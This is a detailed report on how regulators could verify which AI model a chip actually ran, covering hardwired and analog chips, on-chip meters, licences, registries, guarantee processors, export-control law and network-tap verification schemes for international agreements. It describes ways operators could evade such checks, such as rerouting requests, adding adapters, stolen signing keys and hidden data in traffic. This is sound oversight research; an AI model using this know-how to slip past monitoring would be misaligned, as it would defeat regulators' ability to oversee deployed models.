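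Liu and colleagues' Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit (HNLPU) is designed for a much larger model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss 120B. It stores the weights in the routes of its wires. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so each output has 16 regions, one per value, and the wires carry each input to the region for its weight. Suppose the weights are 3, 5, 3 and 5 and the inputs are 4, 2, 1 and 1. The inputs 4 and 1 go to the region for 3, and the inputs 2 and 1 go to the region for 5. The chip adds the inputs in each region, multiplies each sum by that region's weight, and adds the results, which gives 3×(4+1) + 5×(2+1) = 30.

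This arrangement reduces the cost of photomasks, the stencils a factory uses to print each layer of a chip. Liu and colleagues estimate that hardwiring gpt-oss 120B in the obvious way would take more than 200 different sets of masks and cost about $6 billion. Their design spreads the model over 16 chips that differ only in the upper wiring, so the chips can share 60 of the 70 mask layers. The estimated cost falls to $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later change of weights. Liu and colleagues completed a layout for a 5-nanometre process and simulated the system, but they don't report making a chip.

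| Design | Model | What exists | What can still change after manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Working chip | Adapters and conversation, in SRAM |
| Taalas HC2 | About 20 billion weights per chip | Target in August 2026 | Not described |
| Immutable Tensor Architecture | TinyLlama 1.1B; Llama 2 7B on 8 to 18 chips | Software model and small FPGA tests | Attention, token lookup and sampling, on a host computer |
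| HNLPU | gpt-oss 120B on 16 chips | Layout and simulation | Conversation and embedding tables, in on-chip buffers and HBM |

### Does the chip settle which model ran?

If a chip can run only one model, and an answer came from that chip, then that model produced the answer. Nobody has to hash the weights every time the machine starts, and the company can't overwrite them in April. Before relying on this argument, though, a regulator would have to establish four things:

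1. The chip is the type the company claims.
2. Its circuit contains the declared weights.
3. No adapter, prompt or other changeable part has turned it into a different model.
4. The answer came from that chip.

A regulator can't determine the type of chip from the product name. Two Taalas cards with different models could look identical, because their chips would share all but two layers. The 16 chips of an HNLPU would also look much the same from outside, although each holds a different part of the model. Large models would take more work to verify, because they are spread over more chips and replacing any one would change the model. The Next Platform guessed that DeepSeek R1, an open model with 671 billion weights, would need about 35 Taalas cards, and a regulator would have to account for all of them.

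Manufacturing records could help verify which model a chip contains, because they could show which masks the factory used for each batch. Taalas's chips are made by TSMC, which isn't the company under inspection. The records would have to link a set of masks to a batch, and that batch to the cards in a particular data centre. A treaty partner would also have to trust the factory. The Next Platform describes Taalas's work with TSMC as a way to produce chips quickly, and doesn't mention giving such records to an outsider.

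A device identity, such as a key in the chip's fuses or a physically unclonable function (PUF), could show that a card is one the regulator has examined before. A reliable identity would be much more useful on a hardwired chip than on an analog one, because the hardwired chip's base weights are fixed. Li recommends PUFs and secure boot for chips that hold frontier models, but for a different purpose, which is to make the models harder to steal. It is unclear from the published description of the HC1 whether the chip has an identity key.

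Establishing that the circuit contains the declared weights is harder, partly because the declared file and the circuit won't match number for number. Taalas reduces its weights to 3 or 6 bits, and Li's method deletes any weight close to zero, which typically removes 15% to 25% of them. A company would have to declare these conversions, and a verifier would have to repeat them. Li hasn't yet tested the converted models on standard benchmarks, so the regulator would need to evaluate the version in the chip as well as the original.

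Chip designers already check that a layout matches the circuit they intended, and the HNLPU layout passed that check. Designers run this check on their own files before manufacture, so a regulator would need access to those files, a way to derive the intended circuit from the declared weights, and evidence that the factory used the same layout.

Physical inspection would not rely on the designer's word. Specialists can remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each under an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. Li estimates that this would take three to six months for a chip made on an older 28-nanometre process, with equipment that costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. The HC1 has much finer features, though its two model-specific layers might reduce the work, as might the HNLPU's use of upper wiring. Li's estimate doesn't cover either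 design. Inspection also destroys the chip, so the result applies to the remaining chips only if they were made from the same masks.

Li gives these figures as the cost of stealing a model and treats the difficulty as a selling point. It is a drawback for a verifier, because weights that are hard for a thief to read from the chip are also hard for an inspector to read. Li doesn't discuss inspecting a chip to confirm that it contains the declared model.

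Checking the chip with test inputs is cheaper. A fixed digital circuit should add its numbers in the same order every time, so its answers ought to be easier to reproduce than a GPU's. Outsiders can already send inputs to an HC1 through Taalas's public chatbot, but to predict its answers exactly, they would need to know how Taalas converted the weights. Comparing the chip with Meta's 16-bit original isn't a good substitute, because DiFR, the token-scoring test, treats a 4-bit copy as a fault and might well flag an HC1 that runs the claimed model with 3-bit weights. The Next Platform's published results for the chip cover speed and cost but include no such comparison.

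Even with the right weights in the circuit, other parts of the system can change the model's behaviour. Taalas's HC1 chip accepts adapters, and the system prompt comes from outside the chip. SiliconANGLE's statement that a finished Taalas chip runs the model it was built for "and nothing else" is therefore true only of the base weights.

The research designs also leave part of the system outside the fixed circuit. The HNLPU keeps its embedding tables, the weights that turn each token into a list of numbers, in rewritable memory. Li's chip has no rewritable memory, but an ordinary computer handles attention and chooses each word. Li also suggests a hybrid that would hardwire 60% to 70% of the weights and keep the rest in SRAM, so that owners could fine-tune the model. For any of these systems, a verifier would still need software measurements like those in GPU attestation, covering both the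 chip and the host computer.

Finally, a verifier must establish that the answer came from the chip, and hardwiring doesn't help with this. The Next Platform describes a server with ten HC1 cards and two ordinary processors. Software on those processors routes each request and could send some to a GPU elsewhere. AMD plans, for legitimate commercial reasons, to put Taalas chips beside its own GPUs, which would make such rerouting easier. A signature from the chip on each answer would be relevant evidence, but the published accounts of the HC1 don't mention one.

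The argument is strongest when the concern is that a company will replace the weights on an approved machine, and weak when the company could install a different card, add an adapter or route requests to another machine.

### A model that nobody can patch

Suppose researchers find a way in May to get dangerous instructions out of the model that the regulator approved in March. A company that serves the model from GPUs can load corrected weights on every machine, perhaps within hours. A company that uses hardwired chips has to order new ones, which Taalas estimates takes two months, and then install the cards. For the HNLPU, new weights would cost an estimated $44.3 million, not counting the chips themselves.

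In the meantime, the company can switch the service off, filter requests, or change the system prompt. On an HC1, it could also load an adapter that corrects the behaviour. These changeable parts make it harder for a regulator to tell which model is running, but they are also the only quick way to repair the model, and a chip without them could not be fixed at all.

Withdrawing a model is difficult for the same reason. A company can delete a file from its servers, but a hardwired card that it has sold or lost will keep running the old model for whoever has it. Someone would have to find the card to stop this, which is one argument for a registry of chips.

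How much this matters depends on how often models need to change. Li thinks hardwired chips suit products updated every one to two years, such as software for medical diagnosis, but not models that get monthly updates, learn as they run or adapt to each user. Models may need replacing sooner than that, since Li notes that Meta released Llama 3.1 about three months after Llama 3. The Next Platform is more hopeful, arguing that major releases are becoming less frequent and that users grow attached to particular models. Liu and colleagues calculate that the HNLPU would deliver 8.57 times as much output per dollar as H100s over three years, even with new weights every year.

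Those calculations cover planned improvements. Yearly replacement may be fine for a model that has only fallen behind its rivals, but not for one with a serious safety fault. Willison points out that the HC1's version of Llama dated from July 2024, about nineteen months before the chip appeared, and supposes that the lead time for new models is long.

### A programmable circuit inside a fixed chip

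Das, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference*, propose putting a small FPGA inside a language-model chip whose other circuits can't change. They assume that the main chip may be compromised by an attack while it runs or by a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture. The FPGA is the trusted part, and it accepts a new configuration only through a protected start-up and update process. A key derived from a PUF can lock that configuration to one chip.

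The FPGA would monitor the main circuits for signs of tampering, such as odd timing or voltage, operations in the wrong order, or changes to the scaling factors that quantised weights depend on. If it found a fault, engineers could load new logic into it to bypass the damaged part without replacing the chip. It could also run the most sensitive calculations itself, though Das and colleagues expect this to add the most delay and hardware.

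Das and colleagues haven't built any of this, and they rate each idea as low, medium or high without measurements. They rate monitoring and patching high for security and adaptability and medium for cost, and place both at the research stage. They warn that the monitor's thresholds need careful calibration to avoid false alarms, and that someone has to be able to verify the patches.

Das and colleagues propose the circuit for accelerators that load their weights from memory, to protect the chip from attackers. They don't present it as a way to tell a regulator which model ran. In a hardwired chip, a similar circuit might repair faulty control logic, but the weights that produced a dangerous answer would still be there. It would also add a changeable part whose configuration the verifier would have to check.

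## Meters, licences and guarantee processors

Das and colleagues propose putting a trusted circuit inside an AI chip to protect it from attackers. Other researchers want trusted circuits that hold the chip's owner to rules by counting how much the chip computes, stopping it when a permit expires, or reporting what it runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 governance mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to working. Most concern the training of large models, so they are only indirectly relevant to the March-and-April question.

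### Counting operations

A meter counts a chip's arithmetic, usually in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Regulators use the total for a training run as a rough guide to how dangerous the model might be. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses a systemic risk. Companies report these totals themselves, and Ansari found that neither the EU, the US nor the UK had an independent technical way to check them.

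The cheapest meter would use counters already on the chip. An H100 can count its floating-point operations, memory accesses and data traffic, but NVIDIA built these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner.

James Petrie, a researcher on chip governance, has proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. If each block had 40,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is tight for a block that also has to withstand physical attacks.

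A meter's count of operations can help a regulator estimate a model's size. A language model does roughly two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token and one with 8 billion needs about 16 billion. A regulator who also had a reliable count of tokens might notice if the company had moved all its users to the smaller model. But a copy of the larger model without its safety training would need as many operations as the original, so the meter would give the same reading.

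### Licences that expire

A hardware licence is a signed permit that lets a chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. In Petrie's design, each security block checks the licence's signature with a public key fixed in the chip. The block also generates fresh random numbers so that nobody can reuse an old licence. When the allowance runs out, the block switches off logic the chip needs. A milder scheme, in a RAND report that Ansari cites, would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance. RAND compares this scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that locks and unlocks processor features.

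A valid licence shows that someone authorised the chip to run, but not which model it ran. An authority could issue a licence for one model, but something else on the chip would have to check the weights. Licences are mainly useful to a regulator as leverage, because it could refuse to renew the licence of a company that blocked an audit.

That leverage also raises the main political objection. Ansari expects chip-importing countries to resist giving a few chip-producing states the power to switch off their chips. One answer is to require several governments to approve a large training run cryptographically before it starts, but Ansari considers this speculative and says no prototype exists.

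### Registries and locations

A chip registry gives every advanced chip an identity and records what happens to it from manufacture to disposal. It is one of the more practical proposals because few factories make these chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen could make logic chips below 14 nanometres.

The registry also needs a way to check where a chip is. A server at a known location can send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

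A registry gives the regulator a list of chips to account for, but a GPU's identity and location don't reveal which model it runs. If a company provides evidence for its GPUs and the registry shows that it also has 10,000 TPUs, the regulator knows to ask about the TPUs. An entry for a hardwired chip would be more informative if it recorded the base model built into the chip at manufacture.

### The guarantee processor

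FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is the most ambitious of these proposals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a guarantee processor on the device that would make verifiable claims about the AI chip's past and future behaviour. It would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure, between the AI chip and the outside world, and monitor all instructions and data going in and out. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable itself by blowing fuses.

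According to Ansari, the design could support claims about how much the chip computed, what data it trained on, what properties the model has and how the company deploys it. It could also support negative claims, such as that the chip did not perform a certain operation. The processor could help with the March-and-April question because it could monitor the weights entering the chip and the answers leaving it. In principle, it could measure the weights and link them to an answer, neither of which the standard GPU report does. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, though, so a verifier would have to combine evidence from all of them.

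The verifier must also trust whoever made the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security modules are good enough for rival states, because the manufacturers plan for weaker attackers and rush to release new chips. Aarne and Petrie prefer open designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, or a new one that the states develop together.

If states can't agree on a design, two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor, and every device could contain both. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think that a rise in overhead from, say, 5% to 10% would be tolerable. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so one bloc's enclosure might go inside the other's.

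FlexHEG also needs a registry, because a chip without a guarantee processor could run any model unobserved. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to oversee production and keep track of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. They accept that small amounts of computing would go untracked, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models.

All the chip's traffic would pass through the guarantee processor, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much this would slow the chip down. The processor's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they say early versions may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years.

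### How ready they are

Ansari's scale has four levels. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or are already in use. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What it could reveal about which model ran |
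|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near-term | Nothing on a GPU; possibly the base model on a hardwired chip |
| Location checks in software | Near-term | Nothing |
| On-chip meter | Requires R&D | Rough size, if the verifier also knows the number of tokens |
| Hardware-enforced licence | Requires R&D | Nothing by itself |
| Workload attestation with a TEE | Requires R&D | Potentially the weights and the tests run on them |
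| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D | Potentially the weights behind an answer |
| Joint approval by several governments | Speculative | Nothing by itself |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs, including on-chip metering, proof of training and enforcement built into hardware, are among the least mature. The mechanisms available now are mostly administrative, such as cloud billing records and export controls, although physical inspection is also possible.

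Long lead times make the mismatch worse. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. If work began in April 2026, the chips would therefore become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and the few states that now dominate production may no longer be able to insist on these features.

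Ansari rates workload attestation unfavourably, even though NVIDIA has sold GPUs with a TEE for several years. The two main reasons are that GPU confidential computing didn't support several GPUs working together and that commercial TEEs generally don't protect against sophisticated physical attacks. NVIDIA's newer systems are meant to fix only the first problem.

Ansari doesn't think the hardware has to be tamper-proof. Even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time, so it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear verification. This argument works fairly well for meters, because a cheat would have to alter every chip, but less well for attestation, where one stolen key may be enough to sign false reports. Ansari is more concerned about states adding a backdoor during design or manufacture, because it could affect a whole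 production run.

### What the proposals assume about the chip

A meter needs operations it can count. Many digital in-memory and hardwired designs use whole numbers, so a meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss most of their work. Counting every multiplication would solve this on a digital chip. An analog chip has no separate multiplications to count, because the currents add up on a wire. Someone could calculate an equivalent figure from how often the chip uses each block of cells, but that figure would reflect the size of the blocks rather than the work the model needed.

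A guarantee processor can identify a model only if the weights pass through a boundary that it monitors. On a GPU they do, and on an in-memory chip with SRAM they cross it at least each time the power comes back on. A phase-change chip keeps its weights without power, so they may cross the boundary only once, when someone programs the cells. A guarantee processor could record the intended weights then, but it wouldn't detect later drift. On a hardwired chip the base weights never cross the boundary, so the processor would observe only prompts, adapters and answers.

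A licence needs a piece of logic that the chip can't work without and that a circuit can switch off. This is probably the easiest condition to meet on unusual hardware, since even an analog chip depends on digital controllers. But the designer has to add the switch before manufacture, and switching off a hardwired or phase-change chip leaves the model inside it.

### Chips that learn while they run

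Neuromorphic chips fit these proposals least well. Many pass information between artificial neurons as brief signals called spikes and do little work when none arrive. Some also change their own weights as they run. Kashif and colleagues argue that such chips undermine three assumptions behind AI regulation.

The first assumption is that more computation means more capability and more risk. A chip that works only when spikes arrive may do a task with very few FLOPs, so a powerful system could stay below a legal threshold. The second is that an auditor can inspect a model's weights and keep a record of them. On a chip that keeps learning, that record soon goes out of date, and two chips that started out identical can come to differ. The third is that training happens before deployment, on data that the developer can document. A chip that learns from its surroundings continues training after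 deployment, and people near it may never have agreed to provide data.

The second and third arguments are strong for chips that learn in use. The evidence for the first is weaker. Kashif and colleagues rely on IBM's NorthPole, which ran a language model with 3 billion weights at 28,356 tokens per second on 16 cards. They report that it produced about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an NVIDIA H100. But NorthPole was handling 28 requests at once and the H100 only one. Handling one request at a time gives quick answers but wastes much of a GPU's capacity.

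The work in this example can still be counted. At two operations per weight, NorthPole performed about 170 trillion operations per second, using 4-bit integers instead of floating point. The EU threshold applies to the computation used in training, so running a finished model on a more efficient chip doesn't bring the model below it.

Kashif and colleagues propose two new measurements, one of which is the energy a chip uses to produce a single output on a standard test. Intel's Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to classify a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on a GPU. This measures the hardware's efficiency and would be little help in identifying which model was running.

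The other is more useful for identifying a model. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a flag when a learning rule changes a weight, so the chip can report

weight-change ratio = number of weights changed / total number of weights

for each period. If 500 out of a million weights changed, the ratio would be 0.0005. A low, steady ratio suggests that the model is mostly frozen, while a sudden jump could mean learning or tampering. A regulator could use it to decide when the March evaluation had gone out of date, without ever seeing the weights. However, the ratio doesn't show what the weights changed to or whether the change mattered, and the regulator would still need evidence of which weights the company loaded in the first place.

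They also suggest that regulators classify chips by how easily they can be governed, for instance by whether their weights stay fixed, and that designers build in secure audit logs or fixed limits on energy use.

Neuromorphic chips are nowhere near running frontier models, and Kashif and colleagues supply much of the evidence themselves. They say that manufacturers make these chips in small runs and that researchers still have trouble scaling them up. Their largest worked example has 3 billion weights, less than a three-hundredth the size of a trillion-weight model, and it doesn't learn as it runs. They mostly have medical devices and vehicles in mind, so for now their argument matters more to the regulators of those products than to someone auditing a public chatbot.

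### Which chips the law covers

US export controls define advanced chips by performance. The main entry, numbered 3A090, covers chips with "digital processing units" that reach a certain score. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, gives the formula as

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions. A chip that can do 300 trillion of these per second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, which is enough to be covered. Chips with lower scores can also be covered if they pack enough performance into a small area. In 2026, another notice in the Federal Register moved a deadline in one of the entry's notes to the end of the year, which suggests that the entry was still in force.

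The definition covers more than GPUs. Its notes list TPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors and application-specific chips, a category broad enough to include hardwired chips. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that under the wording at the time, even an ordinary CPU would need an export licence if it exceeded the thresholds.

Determining whether a particular hardwired chip qualifies is harder. Taalas's HC1 would need about 272 trillion operations per second to produce 17,000 tokens per second with 8 billion weights. That gives a score of about 2,200 if its largest inputs have 8 bits, or 4,400 if they have 16. However, the rule uses the theoretical peak, which could be higher.

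It is unclear whether the entry covers analog chips. The entry names in-memory processors but not analog ones, and a purely analog array is arguably not a digital processing unit. An analog chip for language models would also contain digital circuits, but these might score too low to count on their own. Kashif and colleagues warn that export controls based on computing thresholds could miss neuromorphic chips entirely. Many neuromorphic chips would probably be exempt anyway, because the entry excludes chips that are not meant for data centres and score below 4,800.

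The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect smuggling. The first draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), defined the covered chips by their export-control numbers. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version offered in June for the annual defence bill, adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", which might let the Commerce Department include analog chips. The amendment excludes CPUs, network switches and anything not meant for data centres.

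Congress hasn't settled the bill, and the final wording may differ from Huizenga's. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported a July move to add three export-control measures to the defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a set of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

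The industry has reportedly given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him they could do it but put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

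Even if it passes, the Act would do little to identify models. Huizenga's version accepts site inspections, signed statements that all the chips are accounted for, or location checks, none of which examines what a chip is running. It also doesn't direct the government to require kill switches, or hardware changes for location checks. The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, which would amount to a registry. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, argues that this record should be compulsory because it could help verify a treaty later. The requirements wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, so a company serving the public from American data centres would have nothing new to report.

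## Monitoring from outside the chip

Meters and guarantee processors need new circuits in or beside each accelerator, and chips with those circuits would take years to become widespread. Other researchers leave the accelerator unchanged and monitor its connections. The verifier treats the chip as untrusted, records what goes in and out, and later checks whether the approved model could have produced the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs.

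The fullest plan of this kind is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which is meant for an agreement between rival states. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The plan is a working draft, published in 2026 to attract corrections, and most of its sections end with questions for engineers and security experts. Nobody seems to have built the whole system.

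### From network tap to verdict

A network tap copies the traffic passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps to keep records. In Cankaya's design, accelerators used for inference sit in isolated groups of perhaps a few hundred, and everything that enters or leaves a group has to pass through a tap. Suppose a member of the public asks a question in April. The check would work like this:

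1. The question enters over a tapped link and the answer leaves over the same link, among file transfers and other customers' traffic.
2. The tap computes hashes of the traffic, one for each batch of data. It doesn't interpret the contents, so its circuit can be simple and needs no software.
3. A glass splitter sends the tap's output to both parties. The verifier receives only hashes. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
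4. The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes is supposed to contain.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated evaluation environment inside the prover's data centre.
6. The prover supplies the matching traffic and the details needed to repeat the calculation.
7. The prover, the verifier and a third party each have a computer in the environment that they trust. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes, re-runs the calculation and applies the agreed rules, such as whether the model is on an approved list.
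8. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, a result in a format fixed in advance leaves the environment, and both parties see it.

When nothing is wrong, the result can be just the list of hashes that passed. The regulator could put the March model on the approved list and learn whether it accounts for an April answer without receiving the weights. This removes the main obstacle to re-running samples from a closed model. However, the evidence covers only tapped hardware, so the regulator would need another way to find undeclared machines.

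A prover that can't produce traffic matching a hash has failed the check. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a technical fault, a wrong statement about the settings or a different model. If the three computers disagree, no result leaves and both sides investigate, though Cankaya doesn't settle how. Treating every fault as a violation would soon wreck an agreement, but a state that can plausibly blame its violations on faults has less reason to comply.

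Cankaya would replace the evaluation environment with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. Even at zkLLM's old speed of 803 seconds per proof, 100 GPUs could check a fleet of 200,000 GPUs serving a 13-billion-weight model. A day without a failed proof would give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of requests broke the rules, assuming that a proof fails whenever a request breaks them.

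### Trusting glass instead of chips

The design avoids any processor that both sides have to trust, because Cankaya thinks rival states can't build one soon. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip without adding parts or changing its layout, and that the sabotage is nearly impossible to see under an electron microscope. The precedent from nuclear arms control is also discouraging, since after three decades of work, researchers in that field have only the most minimal electronics that both sides trust.

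Both sides therefore only have to inspect simple optical parts. A basic splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine with a microscope. An earlier research note, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, adds that the logic in the taps can be simple enough to inspect physically if the taps only collect evidence and other machines do the complicated checks.

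Those other machines still have to run large models. Each party can pair a small computer it trusts with an ordinary accelerator it doesn't trust. The small computer gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the answer the prover reported, so the accelerator can't copy it. The small computer then compares the accelerator's answer with the prover's.

The other attraction is speed. Cankaya wants a system that states can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, mostly using parts already on sale. The target cost is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has measured the cost of a complete system. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that parts for the supporting physical defences would cost under 1% of the cluster's cost, with guards and inspectors extra. The cost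 of the taps depends on how much traffic a data centre produces besides prompts and answers, and that amount is still unknown.

Parties that don't trust the chip have to guard the building that houses it. In Cankaya's plan, they continuously monitor the perimeter, the cabling, everyone who enters, and any unusual radio or acoustic signals. Inspectors examine random samples of the optical parts and seals, and check who made each device. Even after inspection, neither side trusts a processor that it didn't make itself. A domestic regulator could probably relax some of these measures.

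Two related designs fill in parts of the plan. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway for the links between a whole data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes the contents of the traffic and overwrites parts of the packet headers that could carry hidden messages. When it needs random values, the two parties generate them jointly so that neither can choose them. Cankaya and colleagues intend the gateway for sites with 100,000 accelerators or more, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave re-running the calculations and guarding the site to others.

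*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (ICML 2026) proposes recording commitments to encrypted traffic. The prover must then show that a permitted calculation predicts a randomly chosen output well. A better prediction leaves less room for hidden information in the output. Either party could do the calculation inside an enclosure that the other controls, or the prover could supply a zero-knowledge proof. A prototype is only planned.

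### How two surveys rate the options

Baker and colleagues make network taps one of six layers of verification. Each complete layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, so that the others still work if one fails.

| Layer | What it relies on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Secure chips from trusted suppliers | Some versions common; not yet robust against states |
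| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted, and a way to analyse the traffic | Needs research; some versions could fit existing chips |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Re-running declared work, and checking that it accounts for the chips' total use | Needs research; could fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who know of a violation and report it | Could start soonest |
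| Staff interviews | Accomplices being unable to lie convincingly | Could start soonest |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Already in use for other purposes |

The taps in this scheme intercept data passing between chips. Cankaya prefers to tap the link between each group of chips and the outside, where the traffic is lighter and includes the prompts and answers. Traffic between chips consists mostly of long lists of numbers, which mean little without a record of the calculation they belong to. Baker and colleagues also want small computing clusters that both sides can secure together. Cankaya's three separately trusted computers are an attempt to avoid needing a single computer that both sides trust.

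In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate 37 building blocks of verification for feasibility and development time. They are most confident about the low-tech ones. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to count chips, check random samples against a register and install cameras. A register of chips, owners and locations would take less than a year. Secure location checks built into chips are at least two years away.

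Scher and Thiergart say most of the other mechanisms need years of research. Re-running a state's work requires a data centre that all parties trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order". Their general remedy is to let inspectors in, which replaces some of the hardware. This works better for finding chips than for identifying a model, because an inspector can't see which weights a GPU is using by looking at it. To identify the model, they suggest running the same code and weights in a TEE during evaluation and deployment. That means trusting the chip again, and they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a state.

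### What people have tested

Prototypes exist for parts of this approach. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that Ulyssean in 2025 and the engineering company Amodo Design in 2026 prototyped physical network taps. Amodo is still investigating whether passive splitters work at the speeds of the fastest links inside a data centre. Measured results are easier to find for two supporting mechanisms, bandwidth limits and memory wipes.

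Limiting the bandwidth between servers prevents them from efficiently training a large model together but still lets them run inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on two servers with two NVIDIA A100s each. In one comparison, training sent about 1 GB per second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times the inference average of about 10 KB per second. Image generation peaked at about 700 KB per second, below their proposed limit of 1 MB per second.

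Loading a model onto the GPUs exceeded the limit, so an honest operator would need an exception for it. The prototype's monitoring software also ran on the prover's own servers, which requires more trust than Cankaya's taps do. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect the main threat to come from training methods that need less communication. The mechanism is of little use for the March-and-April question, because the approved model and a substitute would both look like inference.

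A memory wipe is meant to show that a machine holds only what the parties have agreed to load. The prover fills the memory with data generated from a random seed, and the verifier asks for the contents of random locations. The prover must answer within a time limit too short to recompute a missing value or fetch it from another machine.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports overwriting more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of working memory on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, plus an attached disk. From tests on a server with NVIDIA H200s, Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of a larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks. With 15 TB of disks, the wipe could take more than 24 hours, because the test disk slowed sharply after about the first 12 GB. Amodo Design has corrected its figures once, after an earlier version left out part of the security requirement.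 At these speeds, a wipe every few weeks might be tolerable, but a daily wipe would leave a tray with disks no time for other work.

Adversarial testing of complete systems has barely begun. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned 18-month project with 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute will design the attacks without showing Lucid the test plan, and the results will be public even if the system fails. Lucid's first version uses TEE attestation to identify the loaded model, so it doesn't work entirely from outside the chip.

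Lucid Computing also cites a progress review by Amodo that rates the installation of taps, the security of the machines that re-run calculations, and physical audits as "not on track". Attempts to break the re-running step haven't started.

### Does the kind of chip matter?

The type of chip hardly matters for recording traffic, because a tap on an external link can hash an answer in the same way whether a GPU, a TPU or an analog chip produced it. A service that uses several kinds of chip could therefore have one format of evidence for all of them, which vendor attestation doesn't offer. Cankaya and colleagues mention in passing that one packet processor might serve a group of thousands of TPUs.

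Evaluating the traffic depends heavily on the chip. Cankaya says that to repeat a calculation exactly, the environment needs the chip type, the quantised weights actually used, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and the batch size at each step. It doesn't need identical chips if software can imitate their arithmetic. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using an emulator that isn't yet optimised for speed. Alternatively, a party could put the same type of chip in the environment as its untrusted accelerator. A service on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium would need an emulator or a sample chip for each, and nobody seems to have published an exact emulator for TPUs or Trainium.

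Analog chips are a poor fit for this design, and Cankaya doesn't discuss them. Exact re-runs matter to the design because any part of an output that the verifier can't reproduce might contain hidden information, and because the three computers could otherwise reach different verdicts. A second analog chip programmed from the same file wouldn't help much, since it would have its own errors. The ICML proposal could in principle allow for some noise, because its test is how well a calculation predicts the output. But a noisier chip would leave more of the output unexplained, and no one has published a test of how much more.

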